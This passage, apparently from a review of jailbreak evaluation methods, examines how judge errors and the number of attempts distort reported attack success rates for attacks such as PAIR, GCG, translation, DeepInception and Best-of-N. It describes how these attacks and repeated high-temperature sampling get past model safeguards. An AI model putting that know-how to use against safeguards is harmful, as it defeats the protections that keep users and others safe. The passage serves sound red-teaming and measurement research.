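The most direct comparison of keyword matching and usefulness scoring is in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026). Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 AdvBench requests. One judge looked for refusal phrases. Another, the language model Qwen3-30B, followed the StrongREJECT instructions and counted a score above 0.5 as a success. Both results are therefore success rates, so here one can meaningfully be subtracted from the other. Each rate below combines the three models, so it covers 150 cases.

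| Attack | No refusal phrase | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into four low-resource languages | 96.0% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 88.0% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 14.0% | 15.3% |
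| No attack | 12.7% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first by one standard, with 144 successes, and last by the other, with 4. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to the translated requests, one per request. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request into English, apparently because it treated translation as the task. These responses contained no refusal phrase but gave no help with the request.

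The gap was much smaller for persuasion, and the stricter-sounding standard gave a slightly higher rate for the attack that puts examples in the prompt. String matching can also miss successes, because a response can contain a refusal phrase and still go on to help. Averaged over the eight attacks, the rate fell from 68.3% to 26.8%.

A third judge, the classifier from the decoding-settings paper, accepted 62.7% of the translation cases but none of the 150 from DeepInception, which scored 37.3% under the StrongREJECT criteria. Without human labels for the individual responses, we can't tell which judge was right about DeepInception. The 31 responses that Nguyen and colleagues read mostly settle the question for translation, at least on Vicuna.

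The study has other limits, most of them stated in the paper. Nobody has validated Qwen3-30B as a judge in this setting, and the accuracy of the original StrongREJECT judge doesn't carry over to a different model. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it judged attacks it had helped produce. The team ran the experiment once, on three small models and 50 requests, and the number of attempts differed between attacks. They adapted the attacks to their own resources and did not set out to reproduce the published rates.

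For the translation attack, the choice of models matters most. Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B probably understand very little Zulu or Hmong, whereas GPT-4 understood enough to often give answers that Yong and colleagues described as coherent and harmful. So the 2.7% is a poor estimate of what their 79% would have been under a stricter judge, but it does show how badly string matching fails when the model hasn't understood the request.

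Manually labeled success rates on newer commercial models are low too. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, translated harmful requests into four African languages, kept the 47 with the best translations and read every response themselves. For single requests, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). They also cite a team that measured 83% for Swahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the drop to better safeguards, so their low rates don't show that the older ones were inflated.

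### PAIR and persuasion attacks

Souly and colleagues singled out PAIR and the persuasion attacks as effective, so their paper is not a reason to dismiss all high success rates. Later evidence supports their finding on persuasion. It had the highest success rate in Nguyen and colleagues' study under the StrongREJECT criteria, succeeding on all 50 requests for Vicuna but only 11 of 50 for Llama-2. Some of its lead over other attacks may come from using the same model to write the prompts and judge the answers.

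The evidence on PAIR is mixed. It was among the best attacks in the 2024 re-test, but it caused the largest losses in *The Jailbreak Tax*, and Nguyen and colleagues ranked it only sixth of eight. They used a small version of PAIR, with at most nine attempts per request, but the kind of task may matter more than that. PAIR keeps rewriting its prompt until a judge accepts the response, which selects for responses that look good. That may be most of what an attacker wants from a fake news story, but an answer to a mathematics problem can look good and still be wrong. Instructions for making something dangerous are probably closer to the mathematics problem, so a score for being specific and convincing could overrate PAIR there.

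PAIR nonetheless had some success against models that stopped almost every other attack. Huang and colleagues tested six attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and PAIR scored highest, with credit for 14% of the checklist items. Four of the other five scored below 1%.

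## Measuring the judge's errors and correcting for them

Researchers need human labels for a sample of the responses to tell which of two disagreeing judges is wrong. They can also use those labels to measure how often a judge counts failed attacks as successes and successful attacks as failures, work out how those errors change the attack success rate and, under some conditions, correct the rate.

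### From error rates to a reported rate

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it counts as successes. Its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real successes it misses, or 1 − TPR.

Suppose an attack gets one response per request and really succeeds on a share $a$ of the requests. The judge recognizes a fraction TPR of these, which adds TPR × $a$ to the reported rate. It also accepts a fraction FPR of the remaining $1-a$. On average, as Chouldechova and colleagues set out, the paper will therefore report

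$$\text{expected rate}=\mathrm{TPR}\times a+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

Suppose a judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1. If 20 of 100 requests really succeed, the judge marks 18 of them and 8 of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 26%. If 80 succeed, it marks 72 of them and 2 of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 74%. The same judge therefore overstates the success rate of a weak attack and understates that of a strong one. The errors cancel when the true success rate is $a=\mathrm{FPR}/(\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR})$, where $\mathrm{FNR}=1-\mathrm{TPR}$. For this judge, that is 50%.

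The formula also limits how wrong a very high rate can be. Since TPR can't exceed 1, the true rate must be at least $(\text{rate}-\mathrm{FPR})/(1-\mathrm{FPR})$. A reported 95% from a judge that accepts one failed attempt in ten means a true rate of at least 94%. For the true rate to be as low as 50%, the judge would have to accept nine failed attempts in ten. String matching can be this inaccurate, because if the 2.7% that Nguyen and colleagues measured for the translation attack is right, it must have accepted about 96% of the failed attempts to produce its 96.0% rate.

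To get from the reported rate back to the true one, subtract FPR from both sides and divide by TPR − FPR:

$$a=\frac{\text{rate}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For the judge above, a reported success rate of 26% gives a corrected rate of (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8, or 20%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it, with a confidence interval, when language models grade other models. Both formulas assume one response per request. When an attack gets many attempts, false positives accumulate, so a different calculation is needed.

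### Six judges on 2,000 labelled responses

Boreiko and colleagues measured both error rates for six judges. Two of the researchers independently labelled 2,000 responses from four models (Vicuna-13B, Gemma-7B and two sizes of Llama-2) under five attacks. They didn't know which attack or model had produced a response, and they counted it as a success only if it was harmful and relevant to the request.

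The accuracies they report alongside the error rates imply that roughly a third of the responses were real successes. The fourth column below uses the first formula to show the success rate each judge would report if the true rate were one third. The last column gives the true rate at which each judge's errors cancel out. The judge overstates rates below that point and understates rates above it.

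| Judge | FPR | FNR | Reported when the true rate is 33% | Errors cancel at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B with the team's own instructions | 0.10 | 0.06 | 38% | 63% |
| Llama-3-70B with JailbreakBench's instructions | 0.03 | 0.42 | 21% | 7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.04 | 0.18 | 30% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.14 | 34% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 36% | 43% |
| Llama Guard, original version | 0.08 | 0.52 | 21% | 13% |

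The first two judges are the same model with different instructions, yet one would give a success rate of 38% and the other 21%. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that the model often fails to recognize which content counts as harmful, so their own instructions list the main categories. With JailbreakBench's instructions, the model missed 42% of the successes, which supports the explanation that a strict judge contributed to GCG's low rates on that benchmark. The original Llama Guard missed even more. PAIR's early rates came from a Llama Guard judge, so they may be too low, although with up to 90 attempts per request, the judge had many chances to mark one as successful.

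These calculations are only an illustration, because the error rates are averages over four models and five attacks and can fit a particular case badly. Boreiko and colleagues' own results include a 97% attack success rate for PRS on Llama-3.1-8B, with the HarmBench classifier as judge. A judge with a TPR of 0.82 should report at most about 82%, even if every response is a success, and the correction turns 97% into an impossible 119%. The classifier must have missed far fewer of PRS's successes than the average suggests. The correction also turns AutoDAN's 1% on Llama-2-7B into −4%.

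### When the correction breaks down

An estimate above 100% or below zero is clearly wrong, which makes it easier to notice than other failures. The judge's error rates may not fit the responses, or the sample may be so small that chance explains the result.

If TPR equals FPR, the judge accepts successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that TPR is greater than FPR. A small positive difference still makes the estimate unreliable, because the formula divides any error in the reported rate by that difference. If the reported rate is off by 3 points by chance, the estimate is off by about 4 points when the difference is 0.78, as for the HarmBench classifier above, and by 30 points when it is 0.1.

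The judge's error rates are also estimates. If researchers label 100 real successes and the judge recognizes 82 of them, its estimated TPR is 0.82, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 or 8 points. With an FPR of 0.04, a reported rate of 50% corrects to 59%, but the uncertainty in the TPR alone gives a range of 54% to 65%.

In an extreme case outside jailbreaking, a judge checking the work of AI agents that handle transactions flagged nothing in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) shows that the correction is useless here because, when the reported rate is zero, the estimate is zero or negative whatever the judge's error rates are.

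A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers can be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, the difference between one judge's TPR and FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In the same subject, correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates gave a confident lead to the less accurate model. The questions weren't harmful requests, but the problem isn't specific to exams. Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from every model before sharing error rates between them.

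### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Papers that check their judge at all often give only its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that agree with people's. Chouldechova and colleagues constructed an example to show why that isn't enough. Two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the success rates calculated from its verdicts are 46% for one and 60% for the other.

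Half of the attacks on each model succeed. On the first model, the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.76 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.16, so the measured success rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On the second, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the measured rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. A reader would see a 14-point safety gap between two equally safe models.

The example is invented, but real judges err more on some models and attacks than on others. One documented cause is incoherent output. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work showing that common judges count certain hallucinated answers as successes. They suspect that attacks with meaningless suffixes, such as GCG and PRS, produce more of these answers, which inflates their measured success rates. Huang and colleagues, who introduced the decoding-settings attack, found that their classifier accepted responses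 containing only special markers, such as the one that ends a text, and filtered these responses out.

A model can also have an unusual way of refusing. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the PRS team noticed that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had a safe way of responding that both judges, a set of rules and GPT-4, often misclassified as compliance. It rarely saw this with other models. Attack success rates from either judge would therefore make Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was.

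Judges can also miss a successful attack when a response starts with a refusal and then gives the harmful content anyway. Mazeika and colleagues had an uncensored model write such responses and tested whether judges counted them as successes. Matching refusal phrases classified 45% of them correctly, Llama Guard 51%, and their own HarmBench classifier 96%. They also paired requests with harmful answers to a different request, which should count as failures. Matching refusal phrases classified only 35% of these correctly, Llama Guard 73%, and the HarmBench classifier 93%.

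Response length also affects the measured success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the target model was allowed to generate could change the rate by up to 30% when string matching was the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues add that the rates fell as responses got longer, and think a change in the judge's errors is a plausible reason. A longer response has more room for a refusal phrase, which a tight limit may cut off. Two papers with the same attack, model, requests and phrase list can therefore report different success rates because one let the model write more.

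Earlier papers had no common limit on response length, so Mazeika and colleagues considered comparisons between them "effectively meaningless". In HarmBench, they fixed the length at 512 tokens and built their classifier to be less sensitive to it. A fixed limit makes rates comparable, but it can hide successes when the useful part of an answer comes after the cutoff.

A judge's error rates can vary with the topic of the request, even when the judge and the models stay the same. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares an automated judge with human labels on 600 responses from recent models, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Overall, the judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. It missed 33% of successes in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity, so attacks on biology requests would look weaker than they were. For Grok and Gemini, the judge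 had marked half of the sampled responses as successes and half as failures. Such a sample distorts both error rates unless the researchers reweight it, so the figures may not carry over directly to a full test.

### Classifiers and prompted models on 596 responses

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) tested four judges on the same 596 responses from HarmBench's own validation set. One was the HarmBench classifier, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained for the task. The other three were general chat models with short instructions to answer "Yes" or "No". Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct.

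Gao reports the TPR and precision, the share of accepted responses that are real successes. These figures and the accuracies imply that 270 of the 596 responses were harmful, a true rate of 45%. The last two columns follow from the same counts.

| Judge | Precision | TPR | FPR | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 36% |
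| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 3% |

The classifier counted too many responses as successes and overstated the attack success rate by 8 percentage points. The chat models missed many real successes and understated the rate, in two cases by a very large margin. Depending on the judge, a paper could report a success rate of 53% or 3% for the same attack, when it actually worked on almost half of the requests.

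Gao also took responses that each judge had recognized as harmful and added harmless text around them. Putting one sentence of refusal in front made the chat models change between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, but the classifier changed only 0.4%. These chat models would therefore rate a model that apologizes before it complies as much safer than it is. The classifier did change its verdict on 21 of 30 responses when Gao used GCG to search for a suffix that would fool it. Two people then checked 80 of the responses with a changed verdict, and all 80 still contained the harmful content.

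Gao concludes that researchers should prefer a trained classifier. That is reasonable for choosing among these four judges, but the evidence against chat models in general is weak. All three chat models Gao tested are small, and Gao did not try to improve their instructions. With good instructions, the much larger Llama-3-70B missed only 6% of successes in Boreiko and colleagues' test. The comparison also favored the classifier, because its makers had developed it with this validation set.

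The HarmBench classifier erred in opposite directions in the two tests. It had a false positive rate of 0.04 and a false negative rate of 0.18 on Boreiko and colleagues' responses, but a false positive rate of 0.16 and a false negative rate of 0.03 on Gao's. The tests used different responses and different labellers, and either could explain the change. Correcting the classifier's 53% in Gao's test with the error rates from the other test would give an estimate of 63%. The true rate was 45%, so the correction would more than double the error.

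### Correcting for false positives only

Gao proposes a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false positives but doesn't restore the successes the judge missed, so the result equals TPR × $a$. It works for the HarmBench classifier, lowering 53% to 44%, because the classifier missed almost no successes in this test. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the estimate from 8.4% to 7.9%, further from 45%. Gao acknowledges that it doesn't help with judges of this kind.

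Precision also depends on how often an attack succeeds, so a figure measured on one test may not hold on another. With the error rates Boreiko and colleagues measured, the HarmBench classifier would have a precision of 91% at a true success rate of one third, but only 17% at a true success rate of 1%. A judge's accuracy can be high even when its precision is low. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* found that JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate on a set of 330 responses, 73 of which were real successes, but only 64.7% of the responses it accepted were successes.

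In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) use the same correction and conclude that judges often severely inflate success rates. They collected human labels for 6,642 responses to direct requests and four attacks. By their counts, only 1,437 of these, or 22%, were harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. On a balanced part of the data, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

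These results are less general than they sound, because a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already accepted all 6,642 responses as successful jailbreaks. This filter removed the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and left real successes and failures that look like successes. Near-chance accuracy on those does not mean near-chance accuracy on a normal set of responses. The selection also makes it impossible to tell how many successes the first judge missed. Schwinn and colleagues left out the rejected responses because nearly all of them would be true failures and labelling them would waste the budget.

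Even a small share of missed successes can matter, though, when an attack produces huge numbers of responses. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used two judges, Granite and the HarmBench classifier, on four million responses from a small Qwen model. Hand labels for a sample showed that 14% of the responses Granite flagged as harmful were actually harmful, against 79% for HarmBench. But of the harmful responses flagged by at least one judge, HarmBench caught only 30%, while Granite caught 85%.

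The researchers also labelled 96 responses that both judges had rejected, and 3 were harmful. There were 3.8 million such responses, which suggests that the judges missed about 120,000 harmful ones, compared with roughly 30,000 that at least one judge caught. The estimate is rough, because with only 3 cases the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 9%, and the labels count partial or degraded harmful content. Still, even 1% would be more than the two judges caught together. Multiplying HarmBench's rate per response by its precision would therefore lower a rate that was already far too low.

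### Asking the judge ten times

Some judges give different verdicts when asked about the same response more than once. Whether this happens depends on the judge's temperature, the decoding setting that controls randomness. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token, so the verdict should stay the same. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) studied this effect by running PAIR and three other attacks on five open models, with two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges. It counted a success only if the judge returned a harmful verdict every time it was asked.

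Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR ahead of the related attack TAP and of Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request. With the judge at temperature 0, the stricter rule did not change the rates, so the judge's randomness caused the whole drop.

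The paper contradicts itself on the effect of raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1. Its introduction says this inflates the rate from a single verdict by up to 54 points, but in its results the rates fall. The largest change is for Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, whose rate drops from 86% to 32% when ten harmful verdicts are required.

Monteuuis and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that published success rates are "systematically inflated". Random verdicts make a rate less precise but don't push it upwards. In one of their examples, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and the judge accepts each of the other three half the time. A single round gives a rate between 70% and 100%, averaging 85%, while their stricter ten-round rule gives almost exactly 70%. The stricter rule is right if the three borderline responses are harmless. If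 they are harmful, the true rate is 100%, and the stricter rule is off by 30 points, twice the average error of a single round.

The rule is also very demanding. If the judge calls a response harmful with probability $p$ each time, and the verdicts are independent, the response passes $k$ verdicts in a row with probability $p^k$. A harmful response that the judge identifies 90% of the time passes ten verdicts only 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$, so the chance of missing it rises from 10% to 65%. The rule does remove false positives very effectively, because a harmless response that the judge calls harmful 30% of the time would almost never pass. A majority vote would reduce the noise more fairly, since the harmful response in this example would get at least six harmful verdicts out of ten more than 99% of the time.

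Monteuuis and colleagues report no human labels, which they would have needed to find out whether the lost successes were false. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 doesn't answer the question either, because it makes wrong verdicts as repeatable as correct ones.

The small number of requests is another weakness. The results section describes 10 requests, with each attack run five times per request. An appendix calculates the confidence intervals as if there had been 1,000 requests, which can't be right because the requests are a subset of JailbreakBench's 100. With 50 runs, PAIR's fall from 96% to 80% is a difference of 8 runs. The 50 runs cover only 10 requests, so one or two unusual requests could account for most of the fall.

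## Comparing attacks at equal numbers of attempts

Even with a perfect judge, an attack that gets more attempts will have a higher success rate, because a request counts as a success if any response succeeds. Evaluations of the early attacks ranged from judging one response per request to taking the best of 392, so some of the differences between their success rates come from the number of attempts.

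### How attempts raise a success rate

Suppose a single response to a forbidden request succeeds with probability $p$, and repeated responses are independent of each other. One response fails with probability $1-p$, so $K$ responses all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$P(\text{success within }K\text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^K.$$

For a request with $p=0.01$, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. A best-of-392 rate will therefore almost always count the request as a success, even though the model withholds useful help 99 times out of 100. The table applies the formula to the number of attempts in three of the early attacks: four for the translation attack, up to 90 for PAIR, and 392 for the decoding-settings attack.

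| Chance per response | 4 attempts | 90 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 4% | 60% | 98% |
| 5% | 19% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are often not independent. PAIR bases each new prompt on the previous response, so its chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. If the prompt stays the same and the model always picks its most probable next token, 392 attempts are equivalent to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. In its main experiments the median of this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00, so almost every attempt produced a new text. The ratio only reflects exact repeats, so a hundred refusals with different wording would count as a hundred distinct responses.

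The formula also applies to only one request at a time, so using the average rate for a whole list can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose one attack has a 20% chance on each of 100 requests, and another always succeeds on 20 of them and never on the other 80. Both have a one-shot rate of 20%. With 49 attempts per request, the second attack still succeeds on 20 requests, but the first succeeds on practically all 100, because its chance of failing 49 times in a row on any given request is about 1 in 56,000.

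Yong and colleagues' translation attack on GPT-4 succeeded 35% of the time with a single try in a random language. If every request had had that same chance on each try, four tries would have succeeded $1-0.65^4$, or 82%, of the time, which is close to the 79% they reported.

Working backwards from a best-of-$K$ rate to a one-shot rate is just as uncertain. Suppose a paper reports that an attack succeeded on 89% of requests within 392 independent attempts per request. The one-shot rate could be as high as 89%, if the attack always works on those requests and never on the rest, or as low as 0.6%, if every request has the same small chance of success on each attempt.

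Results for each request remove most of this uncertainty. If a request had $c$ successes among $n$ recorded responses, the chance that a random selection of $K$ of them includes at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

With 5 successes among 100 responses, for example, the best-of-10 chance is 42%. Averaging this chance over all requests gives the attack's best-of-10 rate, which can be compared with the success rate of a rival attack that had ten attempts. Researchers who test code-writing models already use this formula. It works only for values of $K$ up to the number of recorded responses.

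### The best of 392 responses against a single response

On Llama-2-13B-Chat, Huang and colleagues compared an 89% success rate for their decoding-settings attack (also called generation exploitation), based on the best of 392 attempts, with a 31% rate for GCG, based on one attempt. They concluded from this unequal comparison that their attack was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues object that the two figures estimate different quantities. A measured success rate estimates an underlying probability, which researchers define by deciding what counts as a success, which requests they care about, what the attacker may do and how several attempts combine into one result. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the probabilities they estimate are meaningful to compare. The test procedures may differ, as long as they measure the same thing.

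Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial that measures two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the standard one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair. Likewise, testing GCG and the decoding-settings attack on thousands of requests would not fix the problem. They suggest calculating a best-of-392 rate for GCG too, using 392 of the 500 suffixes its search goes through.

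They also reran the decoding-settings experiment to find out where the 89% came from. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. They added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0 because the original study had stopped at 1.0.

On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but some that had almost no chance gained a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average. Over 49 attempts, though, a request with almost no chance gains much more from a small increase than a request with a high chance loses from a modest drop.

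Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the gain came from combining random settings with many attempts, and that no particular setting made the model much more vulnerable by itself. This partly contradicts Huang and colleagues, who had claimed that particular settings did. The smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat is an exception, since its success rate on a single attempt rose more clearly with temperature.

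The rerun also suggests that the order of the two attacks would probably reverse if each were limited to a single response, since GCG's 31% is higher than the roughly 20% for the decoding settings. However, the two figures come from separate experiments, and an 11-point gap isn't decisive with 100 requests.

The 58-point lead over GCG is unsupported, but none of this makes the 89% wrong as a best-of-392 rate. Huang and colleagues were stricter than they had to be, because they used a separate scoring model, rather than the judge, to choose the response. An attacker with the same scoring model could do this without knowing which responses the judge would accept. In the rerun, using the judge to pick from all the responses raised the rates only modestly.

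### Repeating the request without an attack

If repetition alone can raise a success rate so much, an attack with 50 attempts should have to beat the plain request sent 50 times. Chu and colleagues instead gave their attacks about 50 attempts per request, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, but measured the plain-request baseline with one response.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0 and without any attack. They succeeded on 83% of the requests. PRS, the best of the 17 attacks Chu and colleagues tried on that model, had reached 88%, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. Repeating the requests therefore seems to have worked about as well as the best attack and better than most.

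There are three reasons to be careful with the 83%. First, the judge was the classifier from the decoding-settings paper, not the one Chu and colleagues had used. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two to agree on most responses, but they didn't test this. Second, many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, and the model had answered 31% of them on the first try. Third, a temperature of 2.0 tends to produce disordered text, which the judge may have mistaken for compliance.

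An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues bears on the last two points. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B without an attack, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. That is the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. When they had asked for only one response, none of their three judges had recorded a single success. With 100 responses per request, the results were:

| How they judged success | Requests with a success |
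|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 100% |
| Classifier from the decoding-settings paper | 80% |
| StrongREJECT criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the authors | about 42% |

Some responses counted as successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The classifier gave nearly twice the success rate of the manual reading, so the 83% from the same classifier probably overstates how often responses gave useful help. The manual reading is also a weak standard because it had no written criteria.

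But even 42% is far above zero, and these requests are clearly harmful. A request that succeeds on only 0.7% of responses has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100. If all 50 requests had that success rate, a test that sampled one response to each would record no successes about 70% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They present this as a hypothesis because incoherent responses could explain part of the increase.

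Repetition works less well on some other models. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced an attack that randomly changes characters in a request and sends new versions until one succeeds. They tested it on 159 HarmBench requests and, for comparison, sent each unchanged request 500 times. With 500 attempts, the attack succeeded on 24% of the requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that these rates were between 3.5 and 22 times those for the unchanged requests, which implies that plain repetition succeeded on somewhere between 3% and 20%.

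Best-of-N clearly beats plain repetition at the same number of attempts, which many attacks in Chu and colleagues' study do not seem to do. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend Best-of-N as a stronger baseline for new attacks.

### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues also showed that a ranking of two attacks can easily flip. In their main benchmark, DeepInception (the nested-fiction attack) got one response per request, while rewriting by the target model ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each. On Vicuna, rewriting had a success rate of 64% under the StrongREJECT criteria, compared with 32% for DeepInception.

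Nguyen and colleagues then allowed both attacks at most five responses per request. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%, so rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. They note that the number of responses doesn't explain the whole change, because rewriting also went from five starting points to one. They ran each version once, on 50 requests.

If DeepInception had had the same 32% chance of success on all 50 requests, five responses per request would have raised its success rate to about 85%. The rate reached only 66%, so the chances probably differed a lot between requests.

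Even when two attacks get the same number of attempts, their ranking can depend on what that number is. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared Best-of-N's random changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. With one attempt per request on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate. By 15 attempts, the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A paper that compares attacks at only one number of attempts therefore doesn't show which is better for an attacker who makes more or fewer.

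Counting a single response can also make an attack look too weak. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied GCG, a variant of GCG, AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR. Researchers usually evaluate these attacks on one final response, for which the model picks the most probable token at every step. Beyer and colleagues instead sampled many responses, at a temperature of 0.7, to the prompts that each attack produced as it ran.

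This raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation, because the attacks could stop searching earlier and use the saved computation to sample more responses. The judge was a version of StrongREJECT, so refusal phrases can't explain the gain, although any judge makes more errors when it grades more responses. The models' safety ranking also changed in some cases. GCG's 31% in the comparison with the decoding-settings attack may therefore be well below what an attacker could have achieved by sampling more responses.

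### How attempts multiply a judge's errors

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge marks 4% of failed responses as successes and its errors are independent, then within 20 attempts it will credit an attack that never works with a success on $1-0.96^{20}$, or 56%, of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a false positive rate of 1% over 50 attempts produces a success rate of 39.5%.

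If an attack works on a request with probability $p$ per response, the judge marks each response as a success with probability $q=\mathrm{TPR}\times p+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-p)$, where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. The measured best-of-$K$ rate for that request is then $1-(1-q)^K$ on average. Boreiko and colleagues measured a 4% false positive rate and an 18% false negative rate for the HarmBench classifier. With those error rates and a $p$ of 1%, $q$ is 4.8%. Over 20 attempts, the judge will record at least one success 62% of the time, although the attack really succeeds at least once only 18% of the time.

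If the attack stops at the first response the judge accepts, that response is a real success only 17% of the time, because real successes make up 0.82 of the 4.8 percentage points. Allowing more attempts doesn't improve this share. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point about programs. When a model keeps writing code until it passes an incomplete set of tests, the tests limit how reliable the accepted programs can be, however many attempts the model makes.

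A judge's missed successes matter less as the number of attempts increases. If its errors are independent, a judge that misses 18% of real successes would miss five in a row only about once in 5,000 times. Missed successes and false positives can cancel out in a one-shot rate, but with many attempts, judge errors mostly inflate the best-of-$K$ rate.

The 56% above is an extreme case because judges tend to repeat their mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts every response to the same 4 requests out of 100 and makes no other errors, the rate after 20 attempts is still only 4%. Most real judges probably fall somewhere in between. Researchers can't tell where a judge falls by checking it on single responses, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that selects the best response.

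Hughes and colleagues dealt with the problem by reading every response that their classifier had accepted. They also set the program to ignore responses that were very short or only restated the request, which the classifier often misjudged. They counted a response as a success if it gave any relevant information, even incomplete, so their standard is fairly lenient.

By their own standard, their review may have made the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 slightly too low. The attack stopped as soon as the classifier accepted a response. If a person later rejected that response, the request counted as a failure, even though one of the remaining attempts might have worked. Hughes and colleagues think this is why success seemed to level off for these two models.

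### Success as a curve

A paper can avoid choosing a single number of attempts by plotting the success rate at every number. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking once, with the request unmodified, succeeded for 1 of the 159 requests on Hughes and colleagues' list (0.6%). Best-of-N reached 41% with 100 attempts and 78% with 10,000. A paper could accurately report any of these three rates in its abstract.

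The curve rises quickly and then slows down because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. If all the requests had been equally hard, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have become 99.5% after 1,000. The same requests also tended to be hard for different models, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fits most of these curves:

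$$-\log(\text{success rate})\approx aN^{-b},$$

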